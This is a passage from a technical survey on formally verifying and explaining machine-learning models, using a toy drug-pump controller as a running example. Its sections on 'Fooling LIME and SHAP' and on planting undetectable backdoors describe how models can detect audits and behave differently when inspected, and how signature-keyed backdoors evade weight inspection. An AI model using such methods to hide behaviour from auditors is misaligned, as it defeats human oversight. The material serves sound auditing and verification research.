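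This procedure satisfies the third premise without requiring anyone to solve a DNF tautology problem afterwards. Every split puts each input into one half or the other, so the final pieces together cover every input. Anyone checking the proof needs to confirm that each split was complete and that each final piece is safe. The number of pieces may still be enormous.

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, splits on the network's internal units instead of its input features. A unit is inactive when it outputs 0 and active otherwise. Once every unit's state is settled, the network is a linear function, and the standard simplex algorithm can determine whether the forbidden output is possible. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, so Reluplex postpones splitting. It temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, tries to correct the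 mismatch, and splits only after five attempts on the same unit. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, which often settles a unit's state without a split. Katz and colleagues report that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for these narrower ranges to settle all the others.

Reluplex was tested on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The designers had stored the system's advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, then replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores four turns to the left or right and a fifth option, "clear of conflict", which means that the aircraft can stay on course. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

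Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one. The domain is a precisely defined box:

- The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
- It is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- It is heading almost directly towards this aircraft.
- This aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the other at 960 or more.

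The box contains infinitely many inputs, so testing could never cover them all. Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient to prove that faults are absent. Reluplex proved the claim for all 42 networks that the claim covered, in a total of just under eight hours. It used about 1,240 splits per network, although 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of states.

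Claims about larger domains were harder to check. Reluplex ran out of time on the claim that a particular network never advises a sharp turn when the two aircraft are far apart in altitude, which covered every angle, every speed in the network's range and all distances up to 60,760 feet. A claim about another network was false. Reluplex found an input on which that network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network.

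The successful proofs have limits too. To save time, Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct result. Their plans for future work include proofs that a separate program could check. The claim also covers only the network's advice. Whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision depends on how both aircraft move, and answering that question is left to a combination of Reluplex and other methods.

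Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. In the 2025 slides *Formal XAI*, Bassan writes that they can handle about 10 million neurons but still can't be applied to state-of-the-art models.

### Counterexamples determine the explanations

A verifier that fails to prove a claim often produces a counterexample, and counterexamples contain the same information as explanations. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved this for explanations that do not depend on any particular input. They define an explanation of an output as a set of feature values that forces that output and would no longer force it if any value were dropped, such as "x2 = 0" for holding in controller B. A counterexample is a set of the same kind that forces a different output.

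They prove that every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. If some pair did not, an input could match both, and the model would have to give two different outputs for it. Anyone who has all the counterexamples can also find all the explanations by listing the smallest sets of values that contradict every counterexample.

For the pump, this is easy to do by hand:

| | What forces a release | What forces a hold |
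|---|---|---|
| Controller A | x1 = 1 and x2 = 1; or x3 = 1 and x4 = 1 | one of x1 and x2 is 0, and one of x3 and x4 is 0 (four combinations) |
| Controller B | x1 = 1 and x2 = 1; or x2 = 1, x3 = 1 and x4 = 1 | x2 = 0; or x1 = 0 and x3 = 0; or x1 = 0 and x4 = 0 |

We can also use the table to decide whether the safety claim is true. Both counterexamples for B require x2 = 1, so neither can occur with a dose over the limit, and the claim is true of B. For A, the counterexample "x3 = 1 and x4 = 1" does not restrict x2, so it can occur with an over-limit dose, and any input that combines the two violates the claim.

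Ignatiev and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm that finds explanations and counterexamples together, using each counterexample to choose the next candidate explanation. For controller B, it could start by checking whether the empty set forces a hold. B releases on (1,1,0,0), so the check fails, and the algorithm reduces that input to the counterexample "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1". The smallest sets that contradict this are "x1 = 0" and "x2 = 0". Suppose it tries "x1 = 0" first. B still releases on (0,1,1,1), which reduces to the counterexample "x2 = 1, x3 = 1 and x4 = 1". "x2 = 0" is the only single value that contradicts both counterexamples, and a final check confirms that it forces a hold.

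The method can still require a lot of computation. Checking a guess and finding the smallest set that contradicts all the counterexamples are both NP-hard, and a model may have exponentially many explanations and counterexamples. Ignatiev and colleagues say this worst case is not often observed in practice.

A related result holds for a single input, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) presents the two results separately. The input's minimal sufficient reasons are the smallest sets that share a feature with every contrastive reason. For Controller A on (1,0,0,0), the minimal contrastive reasons are {x2} and {x3, x4}, so the minimal sufficient reasons are {x2, x3} and {x2, x4}. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), finding the contrastive reasons and deriving the smallest sufficient reason from them is often faster than searching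 for it directly. But the single-input result yields only regions that contain the chosen input, so an auditor who wants a cover may have to repeat the computation for many inputs.

Ignatiev and colleagues tried their algorithm on small networks that tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 5 and 6. They took an image of a 5, turned every pixel black or white, and let only a patch of 20 pixels vary. The algorithm found 20 explanations of one pixel each. If any one of the 20 pixels is black, the network answers 5 whatever the other 19 are. The algorithm also found a single counterexample, with all 20 pixels white, on which the network answers 6. The patch has 1,048,576 possible settings, and the explanations cover all but that one. A tester trying settings at random would have about a one in a million chance of finding the exception on each attempt. The result applies only to that image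 with its other pixels fixed, because Ignatiev and colleagues restricted the search to keep the number of explanations and counterexamples manageable.

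## What feature scores and surrogate models leave open

Local explanations can together form a proof only if each one guarantees the model's output over a known region of inputs. LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used tools for explaining single decisions, give no such guarantee. Both produce feature attributions. In their general form, they run the model on altered versions of an input and calculate the attributions from the outputs, without using the model's internals.

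### How LIME scores a decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one input x. It works in five steps:

1. Describe x by components that people can understand, such as the words of a message or the patches of an image.
2. Make altered copies of x, for instance by deleting words at random.
3. Run the model on each copy.
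4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from x.
5. Fit a linear formula g, with a fixed maximum number of components, to the outputs.

The fit in step 5 makes the weighted error as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's output on copy z, g(z) is the formula's output and π(z) is the weight. The coefficients of g are the scores.

For controller A on the input (1,0,0,0), the copies can be the four inputs that differ from (1,0,0,0) in one feature. Of these five inputs, A releases only on (1,1,0,0), so the formula g = x2 fits perfectly, and the dose scores 1 while the other features score 0. Controller B gives the same outputs on all five inputs, so it gets the same scores, although the safety claim is true of B and false of A.

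Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a formula can fit well near x and badly elsewhere. To help people judge a whole model, they suggest showing a few representative decisions with their explanations, which can uncover faults. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but a handful of LIME explanations was enough to discredit it by showing that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

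### How SHAP divides up an output

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between the model's output on x and its average output.

Imagine revealing the features of x one at a time. Before the first one, the best estimate of the output is the average. Each new feature shifts the estimate, and SHAP credits the shift to that feature. Because the size of the shift can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders:

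φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when the features in S have their values from x. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

If the four features of the pump are independent fair coin tosses, the scores on (1,0,0,0) are:

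| | Average output | Prescription | Dose | Override | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 0.438 | +0.109 | −0.349 | −0.099 | −0.099 | 0 |
| Controller B | 0.313 | +0.109 | −0.391 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0 |

In each row, the average and the four scores add up to the output, apart from rounding. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and it applies only to the input being explained. The excessive dose has the largest score for both controllers, but an engineer cannot tell from either row that it always stops B and only sometimes stops A. More queries would not reveal this difference, because the calculation already uses all sixteen outputs, including A's two violations, and reduces them to an average and four scores.

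The number of sets S doubles with each added feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Lundberg and Lee therefore also propose Kernel SHAP, which estimates the scores by fitting a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but with weights chosen to recover the game-theoretic values. Kernel SHAP typically leaves a feature out by replacing its value with values from other records, and the resulting combinations may never occur in reality.

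### Two models that no set of queries separates

Controllers A and B differ on only two inputs, (0,0,1,1) and (1,0,1,1). An auditor who queries neither input gets the same outputs from both controllers, and so the same explanations.

The same is possible for any model. Let Q be the set of all inputs on which the auditor has run the model, including both the explained inputs and the altered copies. Suppose model f satisfies the safety claim and some input w in the domain lies outside Q. Let f′ be a model that equals f everywhere except at w, where it takes the forbidden action. Since f and f′ agree on Q, every explanation that depends only on outputs on Q is the same for both, even though f′ violates the claim. Choosing each input based on earlier outputs doesn't help, because the same outputs lead to the same next input.

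The auditor can query the pump on all sixteen inputs. But suppose the maintenance code had 64 binary digits and only one code worked. A billion different guesses, each with the override on and the dose over the limit, would have about a one in 18 billion chance of including the right code.

The argument shows that an auditor who wants to rule out hidden violations needs a further premise about the model, such as a limit on how fast its output can change between neighbouring inputs. Trust in the developer is not a safe substitute, because the developer may have reasons to deceive the auditor. The argument does not show that real models hide violations, and f′ may be a contrived case that ordinary training would not produce.

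### Biased classifiers that pass inspection

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that discriminate against real people but look harmless to both tools. Each classifier has a biased rule, a harmless rule, and a detector that predicts whether an input is a real record or an altered copy made by one of the tools. The detector works because the altered copies tend to look artificial. The classifier applies the biased rule to inputs the detector labels real and the harmless rule to everything else.

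They tested the design on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. For the defendants and communities, the biased rule used only race, and the harmless rule used one or two invented features unrelated to race. For the loan applicants, the biased rule used only gender, and the harmless rule used the loan rate as a percentage of income.

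When the attack used one harmless feature, LIME ranked that feature first instead of race for every held-out defendant and community, and instead of gender for 91% of the loan applicants. The classifiers still matched the biased rule on all held-out records. The attack was less effective against SHAP. It moved race or gender out of first place for all the communities, 84% of the defendants and 85% of the loan applicants, but with two harmless features it succeeded for only 71% of the communities and 67% of the defendants. The classifiers built to fool SHAP also matched the biased rule less often, on 75% to 91% of held-out records.

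The attack depends on a detector that can tell real records from copies. It also doesn't hide the discrimination in the model's decisions, so an auditor who tabulated the decisions on real defendants by race would notice it immediately. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a way to foil such attacks. But if a defence relies on a finite set of queries, some other model can still give the same answers and violate the claim, however well the defence works against this particular design.

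### Scores that do no better than guessing

Feature scores can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average value. A patient who receives the average dose therefore gets a dose score of 0, no matter how strongly the model responds to dose, so it would be wrong to read the 0 as "the dose makes no difference".

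Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a far more general result. It applies to every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over some baseline inputs.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

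SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to x. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any way the output could respond as one feature varies near x, and any score for that feature, some model has that response and that score. A model whose output rises with the feature can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls. So if a user wants to know whether raising the feature would raise the output, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat a guess that ignores the model.

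The theorem requires features with more than a few possible values, a baseline that includes inputs away from x, and a class of models, such as ReLU networks, rich enough to contain the misleading ones. Because the theorem describes the worst case and trained networks might not reach it, the team also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and used 20 test examples to check whether the scores showed which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients (the slope of the output at x) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was comparable to guessing on images.

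Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and querying the model directly. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect with over 90% probability whether a 5% change in the features shifts the output by more than 1%. That figure assumes that the output never changes faster than the input, and the indistinguishability argument shows why an extra assumption of this kind is needed. The number of runs required grows exponentially with the number of features.

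*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The computer-checked proof starts from the fact that equally good models can disagree about which of two correlated features matters more, so a ranking that is right for one model is wrong for another. A model's old explanations may therefore no longer hold after developers retrain it. For a single fixed model, a faithful ranking may still exist.

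### How much data it takes to check the explanations

An auditor may also doubt whether the explanations fit the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many decisions someone outside the company would need to see to check this. They treat a local explanation as a region around x and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. LIME and gradient methods fit this description, at least implicitly. SHAP does not, because it is unclear what region its scores apply to.

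The auditor receives a random sample of inputs with their decisions and explanations, and estimates how often an explanation fits its own region badly. To check an explanation, she needs other sampled inputs from the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the sample size she needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region. If that region contains one person in a million, she needs data on millions of people.

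With many features, regions can be far smaller than that. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model puts the middle sphere in a different class from the other two. A linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or confined to a region with at most 3^(1−d) of the data. For d = 21, that is one part in 3.5 billion. Regions can be larger for tables with few features, where a method called Anchors looks for large ones.

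This auditor has little power because she can't choose her queries. She only estimates how often explanations fit badly, which is easier than establishing a universal claim. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that even explanations that pass the audit may mislead in other ways. They conclude that outsiders such as groups of users can never guarantee that a complex model is trustworthy, and that auditors need more access to the model.

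### What access to the weights adds

More access is also the natural reply to the argument from indistinguishable models. The networks that compute f and f′ may give the same answers to every query, but they have different weights, the numbers a network learns during training. A verifier such as Reluplex uses the weights and can sometimes prove that no violation exists. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show that access to the weights does not always help. They study a dishonest company that trains a model for a client and builds in a backdoor, a hidden way to change the output by slightly altering the input.

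Their first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but forging one without the key is computationally infeasible. The company adds a component that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component determines the output. A valid signature works like the pump's maintenance code, except that reading the program that checks signatures does not reveal a valid one.

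Under a standard assumption in cryptography, nobody limited to queries can feasibly tell the altered model from the original. Someone who has the weights but not the key still can't feasibly find any input on which the two differ. However, she might notice the component that checks signatures, because this construction doesn't hide it. The client could then reject the model without having seen a violation.

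The second result is stronger but much narrower. It covers two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random hidden weights. One uses cosine functions, in a method called Random Fourier Features, and the other uses ReLU units. The company follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one, even given all the weights and the training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

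In the cosine version, a small change to any input can flip a backdoored network's output. An efficient program that never wrongly certifies a network as safe from such changes must therefore reject every backdoored network. Because it can't distinguish these from networks of the same type without a backdoor, it must also fail to certify almost all of those.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept because developers normally train all the layers afterward. Whether the backdoor can survive that training is an open question, so there is no proof that the weights of a large network trained in the usual way can hide a backdoor completely. Both results apply only to efficient algorithms, and a verifier with unlimited time could still find the violation.

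Clients can protect themselves by demanding proof that the training, including the choice of random numbers, was honest. They can also add noise to each input several times and average the outputs, which neutralises small alterations without anyone having to detect the backdoor. But this works only if they know roughly how large the alterations can be, and too much noise makes the model less accurate.

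### Surrogate models and average agreement

A surrogate model is a simple model that developers fit to imitate a complex one. For example, they might train a small decision tree to reproduce a neural network's outputs on a dataset. Anyone can read the whole tree, but what they prove about it holds for the network only where the two agree, so the tree isn't necessarily a global explanation of the network. Developers usually measure this agreement as an average over a dataset.

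Suppose controller B is a surrogate for controller A. The two agree on 14 of the 16 possible inputs, or 87.5%. They agree on every entry in a log where the override, the code and an excessive dose never occur together. B never releases an excessive dose, but A does on the two inputs where they disagree.

Average agreement does support a weaker claim about how often the model takes the forbidden action. If a surrogate never takes that action and agrees with the model on 99.99% of a dataset, the model takes it on at most 0.01% of the dataset. With 100 binary features, even 99.99% agreement over all possible inputs would leave about 10²⁶ inputs on which the model could take the forbidden action.

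### Bounding the largest disagreement

A universal claim requires a limit on the worst disagreement instead of the average one. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose to compute it directly. They compare a model f with a reference model f₀ that experts already consider safe, such as an established medical risk score or a version that has been in use for years. The quantity they look for is

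max D(f(x), f₀(x)), over all x in C

where D measures how far apart two outputs are. C is the certification set, which is meant to contain every input the model could conceivably receive, including improbable ones such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C.

Suppose a reference pump controller never gives an excessive dose a release score above 0.2, and the new controller's score is within 0.25 of the reference score on every input in C. The new controller's score is then at most 0.45 for any input in C with an excessive dose. If the pump releases a dose only when the score is 0.5 or more, none of these inputs can trigger a release.

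How hard the maximum is to compute depends on the type of model:

- **Decision trees.** A tree divides the inputs into boxes, called leaves, and gives one output for each. If both models are trees, it is enough to compare the outputs of every pair of leaves that overlap within C. Trees with 100 and 50 leaves need at most 5,000 comparisons.
- **Additive models.** These add up a separate function of each feature, and linear models are a special case. If C lets the features vary independently, an engineer can maximise each function on its own and add the results, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of features. The reference can be a tree or, under some extra conditions, another additive model.
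- **Tree ensembles.** These combine the outputs of many trees. Checking every combination of overlapping leaves can take too long, but the search can stop at any time and still give an upper and a lower limit on the deviation. The upper limit is enough for a safety claim.

In a simplified mortgage example, Wei and colleagues compared a decision tree with a new additive model. The applicants whom the new model favoured most, relative to the tree, all had debts that were too high for their income, with a ratio above 52%. The tree gave them a low probability of approval and the new model a much higher one, partly because they had asked for preapproval. An expert might side with the tree here. In other cases the tree may be too crude and the new model right, so Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate rather than assuming it is a fault.

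Specialised methods for neural networks are left to future work. For now, the only option is a general search that queries the model for ever larger deviations. Its theoretical guarantees depend on assumptions about how smoothly the difference between the two models varies. These guarantees improve only when both models are interpretable, in the sense that their inputs divide into a few regions where the output changes smoothly.

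## How hard local and global explanations are to compute from input features

How hard it is to compute sufficient reasons, or to bound the largest disagreement between two models, depends on the type of model. In a 2024 paper, Bassan and colleagues proved that global explanations are often no harder to compute than local ones, even though they have to hold for all inputs rather than just one. For neural networks and decision trees, some global explanations are easier to compute than their local counterparts.

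### Five questions about three types of model

The 2024 paper compares neural networks made of ReLU units, decision trees and linear models. A linear model adds up the weights of the features that are 1 and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. For each type of model there are five questions about a single decision:

- **Check:** Is a given set of features a sufficient reason?
- **Smallest:** Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?
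- **Necessary:** Does every sufficient reason include a given feature?
- **Redundant:** Do all minimal sufficient reasons leave out a given feature?
- **Count:** If the features in a given set stay fixed, what share of the settings of the other features leaves the output unchanged?

In the global version of the first four questions, the property must hold for every input. The global count is the total number of settings over all inputs.

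| Question | Neural network, local | Neural network, global | Linear model, local | Linear model, global | Decision tree, local | Decision tree, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete | P | P |
| Smallest | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete | NP-complete | P |
| Necessary | P | coNP-complete | P | P | P | P |
| Redundant | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | P |
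| Count | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | P | P |

The table contains fifteen local–global pairs. If the complexity classes differ, as most researchers believe, the global version is harder in three pairs and easier in four. In the other eight, both versions are in the same class.

Checking a given reason for a neural network is coNP-complete either way, despite the extra "for every" in the global definition.

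Necessity is one of the properties that are harder to check globally than locally. A binary feature is necessary for a decision exactly when changing it alone flips the output, so the local check takes two runs of the network. A feature is globally necessary if changing it alone flips the output on every input. In the model that acts when an even number of features are 1, all features are globally necessary. Neither pump controller has any globally necessary features, because when all four features are 0, no single change releases the drug. Bassan and colleagues show that the global check is hard by building a network from a logical formula. The network outputs 1 when the formula is true and an extra switch is on. Flipping the switch changes the output on every input only if the formula is always true, and recognising such formulas is coNP-complete.

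The local question is easy to answer only when features have a limited number of values. If a feature is continuous, nobody can try all its values, and the local question becomes NP-complete for neural networks. The local and global versions of the check both remain coNP-complete.

Showing that a feature is redundant can be harder for one decision than for all decisions. Suppose a lender has to show that age played no part in one decision, in the strict sense that no minimal sufficient reason for the decision includes age. For a neural network this is Π₂ᵖ-complete, but showing that age plays no part in any decision is only coNP-complete. If the model ignores age altogether, its developer can prove the global statement, and the local one follows. The local question is hard when the model uses age for some applicants and the lender has to show that this applicant wasn't one of them.

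### Why the smallest global reason is easier to find

The smallest sufficient reason for one decision of a neural network is hard to find because there may be exponentially many candidate sets of features, and checking even one of them is coNP-complete. A verifier can do each check, but if the standard conjectures hold, no method can always find the smallest sufficient set using a number of checks polynomial in the number of features.

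A classifier has exactly one global sufficient reason that cannot be shrunk. We can also see this by changing features one at a time. If changing several features together alters the output, then making the same changes one by one must alter it at some step, and that step changes only one feature. To find which features matter for at least one input, it is therefore enough to consider changes to single features.

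This shortcut isn't available for a single decision. Controller A withholds the drug on input (1,0,0,0). To release it without changing the dose, someone has to both switch on the override and enter the maintenance code, so an explanation of this decision has to treat the two as a pair. A global explanation also covers (1,0,0,1), where the code has already been entered and switching on the override is enough to release the drug.

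The smallest global sufficient reason thus consists of every feature that can flip the output by itself on some input. Bassan and colleagues describe this as a dichotomy in which every feature is either necessary for at least one decision or redundant for all of them. An engineer can find the set by using a verifier to check, for each feature, whether two inputs that differ only in that feature can get different outputs. A network with 100 features needs 100 checks, and their order doesn't affect the result. The dichotomy also explains why the problem is in coNP. To prove that the smallest set has more than k features, one can list k + 1 features, each with an input on which changing that feature flips the output.

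Each of the 100 questions can still take a verifier a very long time, and the answer may just list all the features, as it does for the pump.

With decision trees, a program can quickly check whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason. The set fails to be a global sufficient reason exactly when two leaves with different outputs have paths that do not contradict each other on any feature in the set, so a tree with 1,000 leaves requires at most 499,500 comparisons. Finding the smallest local reason is still NP-complete, because the program may have to check exponentially many sets.

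### Subset sum inside a linear model

For linear models the comparison goes the other way. Take four binary features and a model that outputs 1 when

3a + 5b + 9c + d ≥ T

To check whether {a, b, c} is a sufficient reason for one decision, we add up the contributions of these three features and see whether d can change whether the total reaches the threshold T. On an input with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the three features contribute 12, and d adds 0 or 1. If T = 12, the output is 1 either way, so the set is sufficient. If T = 13, the output depends on d, so the set is not sufficient. The method is just as simple with more free features, since we only compute the lowest and highest totals they allow and check whether both give the same output.

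The global check must cover all eight settings of a, b and c, which contribute 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 or 17. The value of d matters only if this contribution is exactly T − 1. For T = 12, d never matters because no combination of 3, 5 and 9 adds up to 11. For T = 13, d matters because 3 + 9 = 12. Raising the threshold from 12 to 13 therefore increases the size of the smallest global sufficient reason from three features to four, which can't be seen from the four weights without looking at their sums.

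With T = 13, the model is controller B, where a is the override, b is the prescription, c is a dose within the limit and d is the maintenance code. With T = 12, the maintenance code becomes irrelevant, and the override alone can replace a prescription.

The subset-sum problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target, and it is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues turn any such problem into a linear model by using the whole numbers in the list as weights, adding one extra feature with weight ½, and setting the threshold at the target plus ¼. If the chosen numbers add up to more than the target, the total reaches the threshold without the extra feature. If they add up to less, the total falls short even with it. The extra feature decides the output only when the chosen numbers add up to exactly the target. Proving that this feature never matters therefore means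 proving that no combination adds up to the target, which is coNP-complete.

This hardness depends on the weights having many digits. If a model has 100 features and its weights are whole numbers from 0 to 255, the total cannot exceed 25,500. A program can add the features one by one, keeping a list of the totals possible so far. The list never has more than 25,501 entries, so about 2.5 million steps are enough to find which totals the other features can produce. A linear model with coarsely rounded weights is therefore easy to explain globally, despite the entry in the table.

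### From counting to averages

Counting is equally hard in both versions, and the proof shows what a global count contains. Suppose a model outputs 1 on m inputs and 0 on t inputs. If no features are fixed, the global count is the number of pairs of inputs that get the same output:

m² + t²

Controller A releases on 7 of the 16 inputs and holds on 9, so it makes the same decision on both inputs in 49 + 81 = 130 of the 256 ordered pairs. The total of 130 is enough to recover the numbers 7 and 9, but not to tell which is the number of releases. Bassan and colleagues add a feature that removes this ambiguity, so a fast method for the global count would also solve the local counting problem, which is #P-complete.

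Under the averaged definition, a set of features S is a global δ-sufficient reason if its value is at least δ. The value measures how often two random inputs that agree on S get the same output. For the empty set, it is the share of all input pairs that get the same output, which is 130/256, or about 51%, for controller A. In their 2026 paper, Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature to a set never lowers its value. S sorts the inputs into groups that agree on S, and splitting those groups by another feature makes their outputs at least as uniform on average. With controller A's four features as fair coin tosses, fixing the prescription raises the value from 51% to 58%.

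When explaining a single decision, fixing another feature can lower the probability that a random input with the same fixed features gets the same output. For example, controller A outputs "hold" on (1,0,0,0), where only the prescription is present. With no features fixed, a random input also gets "hold" 56% of the time. With the prescription fixed as present, this drops to 37.5%, because a prescription makes a release more likely.

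This difference determines whether a simple pruning method works. The method starts with all features, repeatedly drops the feature whose removal lowers the value least, and stops when any further removal would push the value below δ. In the global case, if no single feature can be dropped, no group of features can be dropped either, so the final set cannot be shrunk.

In the local case, the method can keep more features than necessary. For example, suppose an alarm sounds when two sensors disagree, and each sensor independently reads 1 with 90% probability. Both currently read 0, so the alarm is silent. Fixing both readings guarantees silence. If only one is fixed at 0, the probability of silence falls to 10%, because the other probably reads 1. If neither is fixed, the sensors agree 82% of the time. With δ = 0.8, the method keeps both sensors because dropping either one alone would lower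 the probability of silence below δ, even though the empty set qualifies.

The problem itself is hard, so getting stuck is not just a defect of this method. The 2026 paper reports that finding an unshrinkable local set of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees with independent features, while Bassan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for the global version.

### What a dataset makes easy

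Monotonicity alone does not help much with neural networks, because calculating the average over all inputs is a counting problem. Bassan and colleagues avoid this problem by using an empirical distribution, which gives weight only to inputs in a fixed, finite dataset. They prove that an unshrinkable global δ-sufficient reason can then be found in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. Finding an unshrinkable local δ-sufficient reason remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even under such distributions.

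The global version takes little computation. With 100 features and 10,000 records, the pruning method checks at most 5,050 sets of features. For each set, it groups the records and counts the outputs in each group, which takes roughly 50 million record lookups in total. The model has to run only once per record.

Finding the smallest set is harder, but the 2026 paper offers approximations. For contrastive reasons, a method that adds the most useful feature at each step finds a set larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of records. For sufficient reasons, the bound also depends on how unevenly the value rises as features are added. Both guarantees assume that the features are independent, which is rare in real data. In the local case, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P equals NP, even if the dataset has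 only one record.

These results are strong if the goal is a short summary of the features that usually matter. They also correct a weakness of the strict definition, which keeps every feature that makes a difference on even one input. But a safety claim may be about that one input.

### A pattern of 40 bits

Suppose a model reads 40 bits and takes a forbidden action only when they match one particular pattern. If the bits are uniformly random, the probability of a match is p = 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. With no features fixed, two random inputs get the same output with probability

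(1 − p)² + p² ≈ 1 − 2p

This is about 0.999999999998. The empty set is therefore the smallest global δ-sufficient reason for any δ up to that value. This explanation implies that the output does not depend on any feature, and a model that never takes the action has the same explanation. The strict definition would return all 40 bits, because changing any bit of the pattern stops the action.

Raising δ to 1 doesn't help if the distribution comes from a dataset. A million random inputs have only about a one in a million chance of including the pattern. If they miss it, all the recorded outputs are the same, and the empty set has a value of exactly 1. If the pattern does occur once, the value falls to about 0.999998, so the empty set still qualifies at δ = 0.9999. (An auditor who simply read through the recorded outputs would notice the violation.)

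An explanation under an empirical distribution depends only on the model's outputs on the dataset, so, like a feature attribution, it cannot rule out a violation on any other input.

### What it costs to prove the claim itself

When the domain of a safety claim fixes some features and leaves the others free, proving the claim means checking a single local sufficient reason. This check is coNP-complete for neural networks and takes polynomial time for linear models and decision trees (first row of the table). An auditor who needs to prove that a neural network never takes a forbidden action has no reason to also ask for the smallest explanation of one decision. Finding that explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so in the worst case it is harder than the proof.

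With linear models, the auditor can also waste effort by computing an explanation that doesn't settle her claim. To prove that the linear version of controller B never releases an excessive dose, she sets c to 0 and adds the other three weights. The total is 9, below the threshold of 13, so the claim is true. If she instead asked for the smallest global sufficient reason, she would have to solve a subset-sum problem, and the answer, a list of all four features, wouldn't tell her whether the claim is true.

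Some global explanations do contain the safety claim. *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2026) defines a global sufficient reason for a particular output as a condition such that every input that meets it gets that output. When the condition only lists feature values, Bassan and colleagues call it an absolute sufficient reason. For the pump, the safety claim is that "x2 = 0" is a global sufficient reason for holding. Conditions can also relate features. In the paper's loan example, a bank approves every applicant who has stable employment and whose debt status equals their credit status, meaning either debt with a good credit history or no debt with a poor one.

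For neural networks, checking whether a condition on the input features guarantees the output is coNP-complete, even if the condition is empty and the check is just whether the network always gives the same output. For linear models, this check takes very little memory, and therefore runs in polynomial time.

More surprisingly, Calautti and colleagues prove that checking a condition is also coNP-complete for binary decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees except that different branches can lead to the same node. Their proof starts from a hard logic problem in which the same variable occurs several times. It gives each occurrence its own feature, which makes the diagram easy to build, and then uses the condition to require all copies of a variable to be equal. The check would be easy if conditions could only fix individual features. It is hard because conditions can also relate features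 to each other, so a claim about a simple model can be hard to prove if the claim's domain has a complicated description.

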